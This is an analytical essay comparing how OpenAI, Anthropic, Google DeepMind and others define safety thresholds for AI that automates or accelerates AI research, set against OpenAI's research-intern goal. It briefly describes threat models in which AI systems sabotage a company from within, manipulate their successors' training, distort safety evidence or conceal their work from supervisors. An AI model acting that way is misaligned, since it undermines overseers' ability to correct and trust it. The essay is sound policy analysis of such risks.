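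The LessWrong post dismisses the leading indicator, a model that does research better than the best humans, because it would give too little warning. This seems too quick, since even a few months' notice would be valuable when each month brings five months of progress. But the indicator may give no notice at all, because the acceleration could come first. A company could run thousands of copies of an agent that was only as good as an ordinary research scientist, and together they might speed up research fivefold. It's also unclear whether an agent would meet the indicator if it were far better than people at coding and running experiments but worse at deciding which results to trust.

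The post objects to the definitions partly because of that ambiguity. OpenAI names no test for a superhuman research scientist and doesn't specify which scientists the agent must outperform, or at which tasks. For the lagging indicator, it doesn't explain how to judge whether two generational improvements are equivalent or how to work out how much of a speed-up the model caused. More chips or staff could also shorten the time between generations.

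The pace of AI progress is hard to measure. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality every 4.5 to 14.3 months. The fastest rate in that range is about three times the slowest. If evaluators later measured a halving time of 2.9 months, progress would be five times as fast as the slow end of the range, which would make OpenAI's model Critical, but only about 1.6 times as fast as the fast end. The post adds that many recent gains have come from later stages of training, for which measurements are even less precise.

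This is a serious problem, but the post overstates it by suggesting that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the measurement uncertainty. If evaluators use the same method for 2024 and the present, some errors will affect both estimates and partly cancel out. A real fivefold speed-up would also be hard to miss inside a company producing a new generation every month. People would disagree more about smaller accelerations and about when the several months began.

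On self-certification, the post cites the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Outside organisations had tested that model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but not in self-improvement. OpenAI's September system card for Astra likewise names no outside evaluator for its five self-improvement tests, while Irregular, a security laboratory, ran three sets of cybersecurity tests. The framework allows independent evaluation in any category, but only when OpenAI decides that a model warrants deeper testing and a suitable evaluator is available.

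The main obstacle to outside evaluation is access, which OpenAI controls. OpenAI could argue that the most useful evidence is inside the company. One of its tests, for example, uses real bugs from its own research experiments, which outsiders don't have. But METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic showed that an outside evaluator can study a company's internal research if the company lets it in.

The post also objects to what it calls an escape hatch, a clause under which OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. The clause leaves the definition of Critical unchanged but makes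 the consequences of a Critical rating less certain. The post proposes replacing the whole definition with a limit on the length of task that a model can complete, as judged by an independent body.

### Anthropic's move from a junior researcher to the pace of progress

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024 and has revised it several times since.

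| Version | Change to the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Introduces a threshold for systems that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Splits it into two levels: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating AI scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the entry-level test; refers to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
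| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies that this means progress in AI capabilities, and not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Excludes cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes |

The lower of the two levels from 2025, which Anthropic called AI R&D-4, applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The restriction to remote work excluded tasks that require a physical presence. This definition was much closer to a job description than anything in OpenAI's framework. The word "fully" made the threshold demanding, because a model that did 95% of the job but needed a colleague's help with the rest would not have qualified.

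By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to apply its AI R&D-4 threshold. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed the threshold and kept a higher one, which looks convenient given that Anthropic could barely rule out the one it removed. In its defence, the company had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed AI R&D-4. It was therefore already doing much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

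Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, records in its changelog that the main concern at the AI R&D-4 level was AI systems sabotaging the company from within. Version 3.4 keeps this concern under a separate threshold, which applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive people. Such a system might manipulate how Anthropic trains its successor or distort evidence about whether it is safe. A model could cross this threshold without speeding up research.

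Anthropic gave a broader reason for rewriting the policy. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It came to believe that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine the pace of AI development. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, using the capability thresholds as the starting point for both. Anthropic also stopped attaching fixed lists of safeguards to future capabilities because it had found them too rigid. These reasons explain the policy's new structure, but not why a doubling of the pace of progress is the right threshold.

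### Anthropic's wording since July 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, sets a threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold applies to fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, and Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, because current systems are probably strongest there and progress is easier to measure.

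A model can cross the threshold in two ways. One is to become good enough to "fully substitute" for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times their cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, AI that did the same work for up to $5 billion would count. This test depends on what the model could do, so a model could meet it even if Anthropic replaced no one.

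The other route is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which three conditions must hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. They must improve twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect, and also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
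2. It is plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, and not from more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity.
3. If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

"Double the rate of progress" means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and better methods make each unit of it three times as productive, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Two years at that rate would give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress therefore requires an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one.

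Doubling researchers' productivity would usually achieve much less than this, since progress also depends on computing power. The wording of version 3.0 could have referred to either productivity or progress. Anthropic described the April clarification as a minor update that didn't significantly change the policy, but the choice of reading greatly affects how to interpret its March survey, in which the median respondent estimated a fourfold productivity gain. If the threshold referred to productivity, that estimate alone would have suggested that Claude Mythos Preview had crossed it, whereas if it referred to progress, the estimate is only indirect evidence.

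In its July revision, Anthropic decided that AI doesn't meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in AI progress. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual rate because good ideas had become harder to find, but AI tools brought it back to normal. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than usual. Anthropic reasoned that progress might continue at a steady pace if the two effects kept balancing, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

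The argument is reasonable if the main danger is speed. But in this example the company already depends on AI for half of its progress, and the slowdown hiding that dependence might end. If a new source of chips or ideas appeared, progress could double abruptly, without any gradual acceleration as a warning. Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers some of the risk of depending so heavily on AI. The company could also cross the research threshold by the other route, if its models could replace the whole staff. Neither the sabotage threshold nor this other route provides an early sign that research is about to speed up.

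Anthropic's pace test is stricter than OpenAI's lagging indicator in most respects. It requires a doubling instead of a fivefold increase, has no minimum duration and can apply to acceleration that the company only expects. It also requires only a "plausible" connection to AI, while an OpenAI model must be "causing" the improvement. In other respects, Anthropic's test leaves the company more discretion. Its baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, instead of progress in one fixed year, and the company must also judge that even greater acceleration is likely. Those judgements could delay a finding even after the rate of progress had doubled.

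Anthropic's threat model resembles OpenAI's but goes further in two ways. Faster AI research could bring forward every other danger in the policy, including new biological weapons, before anyone has prepared for them. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, they might also be able to manipulate the evidence people use to judge whether those systems are safe. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. AI R&D-4 had been an earlier threshold, but it was not easy to measure by the end of its use.

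### Google DeepMind's separate levels for speed and automation

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate thresholds for accelerating AI development and automating it. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost as the human team.

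Separating acceleration from automation makes sense because either can happen without the other. A coding agent that helped every researcher work faster could accelerate progress while people still made all the important decisions. A model might be able to do the work of any research team but have little effect on the pace of progress if the company hadn't deployed it widely or lacked the computing power to run many copies. OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's threshold each cover both situations, and either situation is enough to cross them. Google DeepMind could report under its framework that it had crossed one level and not the other.

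The automation level is more concrete than OpenAI's superhuman scientist because it compares the model with existing teams. It is still a high bar, since "any team" means that success with most teams wouldn't be enough. It is also stricter about cost than Anthropic's threshold, which allows an AI workforce to cost up to five times as much as the people it replaces.

The acceleration level has become vaguer over time. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration. In February 2025, the company changed the example to a doubling of overall AI progress compared with 2020–2024. The September version has neither a number nor a baseline period, so evaluators have to decide what "substantially" faster means. It also refers to a model that people have already used to accelerate research, whereas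 the February version included models that could be used that way. The level is therefore reached only after the acceleration has happened, and any advance warning has to come from the automation level.

Google DeepMind worries that AI progress could become destabilisingly fast, and that powerful models could spread before anyone has made them safe. The 2025 revision of its safety policy added the risk that a model that can accelerate AI research might act in ways nobody directed.

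### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Other companies agree even less about whether research automation needs its own threshold. METR notes that the policies share some elements but that each reflects a distinct approach to managing risk.

Amazon's framework, published in February 2025, has a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it when it could replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks, such as faster development of weapons or cyberattacks. The threshold doesn't measure pace, so a model could greatly accelerate Amazon's research without crossing it as long as people were still needed.

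Microsoft's framework from the same month places AI research within a wider category called advanced autonomy. A model can reach the category's high level by completing a range of general tasks that would take a person several days, while recovering from complex errors, or by doing the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. The threshold depends on the kind and length of work a model can do, and doesn't require any effect on the speed of research. Of all these thresholds, Microsoft's most resembles OpenAI's description of a research intern.

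Meta's February 2025 framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but set no threshold for AI research. xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control. It relied on behavioural tests for loss of control, such as how often a model lies, and set no threshold for research automation. Under either framework, a company could automate all of its AI research without crossing a threshold, unless the resulting models were dangerous in some other way.

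## Whether the goals and the thresholds describe the same capability

OpenAI defines its research intern and its automated researcher by the work they can do. Its safety thresholds, like Anthropic's, mostly concern AI's effect on a whole company, either how much more its researchers get done or how quickly its models improve. But a goal and a threshold can be worded differently and still describe the same capability. One way to check is to ask whether a system that met the goal would have to cross the threshold, and vice versa.

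### The definitions side by side

The table compares the two OpenAI goals with the thresholds of three companies. A dash means the definition doesn't specify the feature. OpenAI's thresholds come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

| Definition | What it rates | Human comparator | Human involvement | Task length | Reliability | Baseline | Duration |
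|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research intern | A system | "A skilled researcher", to measure task length | Direction | Includes some tasks of "a few days" | – | – | – |
| OpenAI automated researcher | A system | – | Supervision | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI High | A model's impact on researchers | A mid-career research engineer assistant for each researcher | – | – | "Highly performant" | 2024 | – |
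| OpenAI Critical, leading indicator | An agent | Better than human research scientists | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI Critical, lagging indicator | The pace of new model generations | – | – | – | – | 2024 | "Several months" |
| Anthropic AI R&D-4 (dropped in February 2026) | A model | An entry-level, remote-only researcher | None | The whole job | "Fully" | – | – |
| Anthropic, replacement route | The company's models | All its research scientists and engineers | None | The whole job | "Fully" | – | – |
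| Anthropic, pace route | The pace of AI progress | – | – | – | – | Expected pace, and fastest extended pace without much AI help | – |
| Google DeepMind automation | A model | Any Google team that works on improving AI | None | The whole job | "Fully" | – | – |
| Google DeepMind acceleration | The pace of AI progress | – | – | – | – | Historical rate | – |

Most of the table cells that would allow a direct comparison are empty. OpenAI refers to a human worker in both its intern definition and its High threshold, but it uses the skilled researcher in the first to indicate how long a task is and the mid-career engineer in the second to indicate how much help researchers get. The automated researcher and the Critical threshold have even less in common. OpenAI describes the automated researcher by its subject matter and by the people supervising it, but neither indicator for Critical mentions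 supervision.

The intern is also a "system", whereas OpenAI rates individual models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, below High. A researcher's working assistant may combine several models, using each for the tasks it does best. Two models could therefore each fall below High but together help every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would.

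### How much automation a speed-up requires

Several of the thresholds depend on the overall pace of research. Agents can complete many more tasks without speeding up research by the same amount, and two simple models show how large the difference can be.

Applying Amdahl's law to research means assuming that its steps are done one after another. Even if AI took no time, it would have to do half of the work to double the speed of research, and 80% to make research five times as fast. If AI works ten times as fast as people, those shares rise to 56% and 89%. If it works only five times as fast, it has to do all of the work to make research five times as fast.

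The law assumes that steps can't overlap, that the mix of steps stays the same and that AI does the work as well as people did. It measures the share of work by time, not by number of tasks. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which people spend six designing, coding and analysing, and four waiting for training runs. Agents that did all the human work instantly would cut the project to four weeks, making it 2.5 times as fast, which is still only half of OpenAI's fivefold pace. OpenAI expects its own research to follow this pattern. It writes that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort, and that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

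The other model treats agents as extra staff who work in parallel. Suppose that computing power stays the same and the pace of progress grows as *L* to the power *a*, where *L* is the amount of research labour relative to a baseline. If *a* = ½, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and a fivefold pace takes 25 times. This model assumes that an agent's work can substitute for a researcher's, and that returns diminish because additional workers duplicate one another's ideas and share the same chips.

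A fivefold pace takes about ten times the labour if the exponent *a* is 0.7, but more than 200 times if it is 0.3. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's threshold specifies an exponent, although Anthropic warns in a footnote that doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

There is a further difficulty in that footnote's example, where computing power and methods each contribute a threefold gain a year, or ninefold together. Doubling that pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still only triples, methods must improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of improvement in one. On the square-root assumption, making research on methods go three times as fast takes nine times the labour instead of four. A fivefold overall pace would need methods to improve nine times as fast, which takes 81 times the labour.

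| Overall speed-up | Share of work automated, if AI is instant | Share of work automated, if AI is ten times as fast | Labour needed, if all progress comes from research | Labour needed, if half of normal progress comes from more computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 37% | 2.25 times | 4 times |
| 2 times | 50% | 56% | 4 times | 9 times |
| 5 times | 80% | 89% | 25 times | 81 times |

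Published estimates fit the square-root model, but only loosely. Anthropic's research staff gave a median estimate of a fourfold productivity gain in March, and METR later estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, which matches the square root of four. But METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, which would put the exponent anywhere between about 0.07 and 0.77. The staff also probably overestimated their gain, and METR studied a later period. The figures support the general point that pace rises more slowly than productivity, but they can't be used to estimate how much labour a fivefold pace would take.

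OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives some evidence that computing power is scarce even at a leading company. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power its researchers allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The computing power they allotted to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers apparently had other experiments waiting. Those experiments may have been less valuable and only filled idle chips, but if computing power had been plentiful, there would have been less reason for them to wait until Astra's share was free.

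Agents could loosen this limit by getting more work out of each chip. OpenAI tests for that ability in two of its five self-improvement evaluations. In one, a model must write faster low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. In the other, it must train a small language model on a single chip as quickly as possible. The best human solution cuts the training time by about 72%, so the same chip could do roughly 3.6 times as many runs. Astra outperformed its predecessor on this test, though OpenAI cautions that success in such a small setup doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and run training at the scale of a leading model. If gains of this size did carry over to that scale, the labour figures in the table would be too high.

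### The automated researcher and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's earlier wording made the goal sound almost identical to the threshold. In the October 2025 livestream, Pachocki said the company wanted "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Six months earlier, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had described Critical self-improvement as "fully automated AI R&D". If OpenAI had announced that it had built such a researcher, it would have found it hard to deny that it had reached the Critical threshold, even though a Critical rating formally depends on the two indicators. The September 2026 wording, a system that "can work under human supervision", removes the overlap. The change makes it easier for OpenAI to reach its goal without a Critical rating, though nothing suggests that OpenAI made it for that reason.

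Under the new wording, a system could meet the goal and fall well short of Critical. For example, OpenAI might build agents about as good as a typical research scientist, which choose experiments, run deep learning projects for weeks and report to a person who can stop them. The agents might need so much computing power that OpenAI could run only enough of them to double its research labour. On the square-root assumption, research would then move about 1.4 times as fast. OpenAI could fairly announce an automated researcher, but the agents would not be superhuman or bring research close to a fivefold speed-up.

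A superhuman research scientist would almost certainly meet OpenAI's goal, because it could do anything the goal describes. The exception is an agent that people could not supervise, perhaps because it worked too fast or concealed what it was doing. Such an agent would meet the Critical threshold but fail the product goal, which includes human supervision. This case is plausible, since OpenAI itself writes that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

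The lagging indicator is less closely connected to the goal. A large number of intern-level agents might increase the pace fivefold even though none could plan a research project. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and each agent does half as much useful work as one of them. Under the square-root assumption, with computing power fixed, doubling the pace would take the work of 3,000 extra researchers, or six agents for every human. Increasing it fivefold would take the work of 24,000, or 48 agents for every human.

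The agents would also need direction. If directing each one takes ten minutes of a researcher's day, six agents take an hour and forty-eight fill an eight-hour day. These numbers are only illustrative, but if they are roughly right, intern-level agents could plausibly reach Anthropic's doubling, while the time needed to direct them would make OpenAI's fivefold pace much harder to reach.

Companies can get around that limit by having agents direct other agents. OpenAI's researchers already start agents that launch subagents. With enough layers, the fleet might resemble the automated researcher that Pachocki described in March 2026, which was to consist of many agents working together. It would then be unclear whether the company had built thousands of interns or one automated researcher. The lagging indicator avoids this problem because it depends on how fast new generations of models arrive,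 not on how one describes the system behind them.

For now, OpenAI's published tests concentrate on the lower threshold. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations for Critical capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it has sections on evaluations for High and on "additional informational assessments", but none on evaluations for Critical.

### The entry-level researcher and a doubled pace

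In March 2025, Anthropic separated automation of entry-level research from dramatic acceleration, treating them as a lower and a higher level of the same danger. But a model could reach either one without the other.

Suppose entry-level researchers do a fifth of a company's research work. A model that did their jobs perfectly and instantly would make research only 1.25 times as fast, because the other four-fifths would take as long as before. The company might do better by reorganising its research to use far more junior labour, for example by running hundreds of small experiments where senior staff would once have chosen five. But it would need enough computing power to run them, so even a perfect entry-level researcher doesn't guarantee that research would go twice as fast.

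If agents did 60% of everyone's work ten times as fast as people, the overall speed-up would be about 2.2 times by Amdahl's law, enough to satisfy the main condition of Anthropic's pace test. The agents might still be unable to do any one entry-level job from start to finish. They might need a colleague to notice when a result looks wrong, or to ask another team for missing data. Because AI R&D-4 required a model to automate the work "fully", these agents would not have crossed it. AI R&D-4 was therefore a less dependable early warning than its place below the pace threshold implied.

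Meeting the replacement test in Anthropic's current policy also wouldn't by itself speed up research. A company that swapped its whole research staff for an equally productive AI workforce would have to buy more of that workforce to go faster. If the human staff cost $1 billion a year and the AI equivalent costs $5 billion, the highest cost that meets Anthropic's threshold, then quadrupling the research labour means buying three extra workforces for $15 billion. Getting to 25 times the labour would cost an extra $120 billion. Anthropic's test sensibly doesn't require anybody to spend that money, because AI prices can fall quickly, and a company that could replace its staff at five times their cost might soon be able to do so for much less.

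OpenAI's and Anthropic's pace tests could also lead two companies with identical models and rates of progress to give the public opposite answers about whether AI research had accelerated dangerously. If automation tripled the pace of AI research from its 2024 level, the pace would probably pass Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, provided that no earlier period without much AI help had been unusually fast. It would still be well below OpenAI's fivefold threshold.

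### Does an intern for everyone amount to High?

The closest of these pairs is the research intern and OpenAI's High threshold, and there are two reasonable ways to read them together.

On one reading, the terms describe increasing levels of capability, with an intern below a mid-career engineer and the engineer below a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI could then have an intern and still be right to rate its models below High. The order of events fits this reading. OpenAI announced its intern on September 6, when its best released model was below High, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra High about ten weeks later.

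OpenAI's tests fit it too. In one, models try to find 41 real bugs that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix, so the tasks are about as long as an intern's. The earlier Astra model scored 78% and was still below the indicative threshold for High. Jungco also describes the intern as a "parallel execution layer" around human researchers, who decide what needs doing.

OpenAI's goals and thresholds would be easier to defend as points on one scale if they used the same unit, but they don't. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* suggests using the length of task that a model completes half the time. It proposes halting development when that length reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher takes to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. Suppose OpenAI's intern completed three-day tasks half the time, which the company has not said.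 Two months is about 14 times as long, so if task length kept doubling every 3.5 months, as the post assumes, models would reach the limit in just over 13 months. That would be late 2027, before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. In May 2026, the post estimated that the limit was roughly two years away. On this scale, the proposed stopping point and the automated researcher could be very close together.

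The other reading starts from the work of a research engineer assistant, who would mostly carry out well-defined tasks for a researcher, some of them lasting several days. That is almost exactly OpenAI's definition of an intern. Although the title suggests a junior worker, the definition measures the intern's tasks by how long a skilled researcher would take. If OpenAI gave every researcher such a system and they all used it, the effect could be much the same as giving each of them an assistant. The company would then already have reached the High threshold, whatever its test scores.

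OpenAI's usage figures make this plausible. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agent's workday was worth even a third of a mid-career engineer's, each researcher had the equivalent of about one assistant. But Jungco is right that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agents spend some of that time on failed attempts and on work that nobody would have hired an engineer to do.

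The disagreement comes down largely to reliability and to how much human time the agents use. Take a task that would occupy a researcher for *T* hours. If an agent succeeds with probability *q*, and directing and checking it takes *d* hours whether or not it succeeds, the average saving per attempt is *qT* − *d*. For a three-day task, *T* is 24 hours. Suppose *d* is three hours:

| Success rate | Average time saved per attempt | Daily time spent on direction to gain eight hours |
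|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 25% | 3 hours | 8 hours |
| 10% | −0.6 hours | Impossible |

At 90%, a researcher could gain the equivalent of a full-time assistant by directing agents for little more than an hour a day. At 25%, the same gain would take a whole day of directing agents. At 10%, the agents would take more time than they saved. This test is slightly too strict, since a human assistant would also need direction. All three systems can complete some multi-day tasks under human direction, so all three meet OpenAI's published definition of an intern. Only the 90% system is likely to have the impact that the High threshold describes.

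A model could in principle reach High without being an intern. It might be unable to finish any multi-day task but complete dozens of one-hour tasks each day, so well that researchers got as much done as they would with an assistant. The researchers would first have to divide their projects into one-hour pieces, which takes time and is often the hard part. A model that helped this much could probably also complete a few longer tasks, so in practice a model that reaches High is likely to be an intern too.

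The ladder reading is therefore right to place High above the intern goal, because High requires more than the intern definition does. It is less convincing about how far apart they are. An intern could reach High without becoming more capable if its price fell, more researchers adopted it, or researchers learned which tasks to give it. OpenAI's five self-improvement tests for the September Astra model measured what the model could do on set tasks, so none of them would have detected such a change.

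## How OpenAI met its intern goal before its model was rated High

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated below High for self-improvement in the system card. Three days later, the company announced that it had met its research intern goal. It didn't release a model that it rated High until November 17, when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. The next day, it published new figures on how often its agents complete the work that researchers give them.

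OpenAI relied on different evidence for its intern claim and its rating of Astra. It supported the intern claim with records of how its research staff had been using agents since January, and it rated Astra using tests of that one model. This difference helps explain the order, which looks odd because an intern that can do days of a skilled researcher's work sounds much like the engineer assistant in the High threshold.

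### The five tests behind the September rating

OpenAI had introduced the five tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, to replace older ones that were no longer informative. Models were nearing the top score on one, Monorepo-Bench. Another, OPQA, turned out to contain problems that no model could solve under the test conditions.

| Test | What the model has to do | OpenAI's comment on Astra |
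|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments | 78.05%, below the indicative threshold for High |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | "Performs strongly" |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model as quickly as possible on one chip | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing model's score on a benchmark within five hours | Chart only |
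| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve machine learning competition problems | Chart only |

The debugging test matters most for the rating, because it is the only one for which OpenAI's commentary mentions a threshold. Besides the 41 real bugs, it includes six auditing tasks. In these, the model has to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments that OpenAI found in real experiments, and it gets no hint about what to look for.

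OpenAI regards debugging as a possible early sign of wider research ability. A bug can waste computing power and delay a result, so a model that fixes bugs well could greatly speed up research. Debugging also tends to involve searching a lot of information without building anything new, which suits current models. If OpenAI is right, a model that falls short at debugging is probably further behind at other research work.

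A score of 78.05% corresponds to 32 out of 41. OpenAI's commentary doesn't give a value for the threshold, only that Astra was below it. The next possible score is 33 out of 41, or 80.5%, so Astra could have missed the threshold by a single bug or by as many as nine. (This assumes that OpenAI counted each task once, as solved or unsolved.)

With so few tasks, luck also affects the result. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of the bugs that OpenAI's researchers run into, solving 32 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 88% for the true success rate. A threshold of 80% or 85% would fall inside that range, so the same model might have passed with a different set of 41 bugs.

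The score is also hard to convert into the help of a mid-career engineer, which is what High is about. OpenAI's researchers had already fixed every bug in the set, so as a group they would score 100%, but probably none of them could have fixed every bug alone. A fairer comparison would give the same bugs to mid-career engineers who had never seen them. Astra would be slightly ahead if those engineers fixed 70% of the bugs and well behind if they fixed 95%. OpenAI describes no such comparison in its account of the test.

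The other tests have similar problems. NanoGPT has a human benchmark, but its training task is very small. PostTrainBench Lite gives the agent one chip and a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little training in following instructions. The agent has to choose the training data and method itself. The 12 tasks pair each of three small models with four benchmarks covering mathematics, coding and the use of software tools.

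OpenAI scores the agent by how much it improves a base model, relative to the improvement in a reference version of that model that has already had instruction training. If the base model scores 20% on a benchmark, the reference version 60% and the agent's version 50%, the agent's score is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. The score is capped at 1, so an agent that far exceeded the reference version would score the same as one that matched it. Another AI model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives a zero if it finds any.

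MLE-Bench Revised consists of 72 problems from public machine learning competitions. OpenAI first generates a pool of strong solutions with a method that uses extra computing power, then ranks the model's ordinary solutions against that pool. This distinguishes models well when they are all close to the top, but it doesn't measure how the model compares with an engineer.

In all five tests, the model works on a task that somebody else has chosen and specified, with a way to score the result. These tasks are closer to the "well-defined research tasks" in OpenAI's definition of an intern than to an engineer's whole job. The debugging test was some of the best published evidence that OpenAI had met its intern goal, because some of the bugs had taken days. The definition includes tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, but the longest tasks OpenAI discussed in its September post took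 four to eight hours.

### The evidence for the intern

The September post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, covers what researchers did with agents, whichever model those agents used. Its success rates cover January to July, and its usage figures run to mid-August. OpenAI tightened restrictions on Astra on August 7, and its staff could use Astra models as coding agents only after an initial period of limited access. Most of the evidence that OpenAI met its intern goal therefore probably comes from older models. If GPT-5.6 Sol was good enough to meet that goal, even Astra, which did better on the debugging test, still fell short of High in the September rating.

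OpenAI's best-known figure, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, measures running time. At eight hours each, 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher at work. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. The increase shows that researchers rapidly came to rely on agents, but it doesn't show how much useful work the agents did.

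Running time can overstate or understate how much human work an agent does. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours adds a full workday to the total, even if a person would only have checked the run once an hour. Monitoring runs was one of the uses that grew most between January and August. An agent might also take 20 minutes to write code that would take an engineer all day.

Spending is a better measure of how widely researchers used agents. At the start of the year, the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at API prices, the rates OpenAI charges outside developers. Heavy use was no longer limited to a few enthusiasts, which matters because the High threshold refers to an assistant for every researcher.

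But use was still very uneven. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth of AI a day, over 11 times the median, so an average such as 3.1 agent-workdays probably describes few individual researchers well. Spending is also a weak measure of value, because researchers presumably don't pay for agents with their own money. A research engineer who costs $300,000 a year and works 240 days costs $1,250 a day. The median researcher's AI use cost about half that, but could have provided much more or much less than half an engineer's help.

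Success rates come closest to measuring the intern goal. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents did what researchers asked and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July across several task lengths.

OpenAI found that people intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This isn't enough to tell how often agents succeeded, but if they completed 60% of these tasks, they completed less than 30% without help. It's also unclear how much help people gave, since an intervention could be a one-line clarification or an hour of rewriting. The intern definition allows either, but the difference matters a lot for a High rating, because an assistant who needs an hour of help with every task saves a researcher much less time than one who needs a short clarification.

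OpenAI's classifier also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If it reviewed 150 tasks, could judge 100 of them and counted 46 successes, the reported success rate would be 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 31%, if every uncertain task failed, to 64%, if every one succeeded. OpenAI didn't report what share of tasks it left out.

In August, OpenAI researchers who ran experiments ran more of them per person than in any month since the company began tracking this in January 2025. OpenAI links the rise to greater use of Codex, but acknowledges that its computing power also grew significantly. Agents may also have made experiments so easy to start that researchers ran more of the weak ones they would previously have skipped.

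OpenAI's evidence about internal technical support is more limited but more persuasive. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. Agents seem to have taken over some of this troubleshooting, but it is only a small part of a research engineer's job, and OpenAI gives no figures on how good the agents' answers were.

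OpenAI cautioned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its usage figures. Its evidence makes a good case that it had an intern under its own loose definition. But to judge the High threshold directly, OpenAI would need to know how much longer the same research would have taken without agents, and the evidence doesn't show that.

### The November rating

On November 17, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and kept GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. The simplest explanation for the change since September is that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra and passed a threshold the earlier model had missed. Without the September threshold's value, though, one can't tell how much of the change, if any, came from a different standard.

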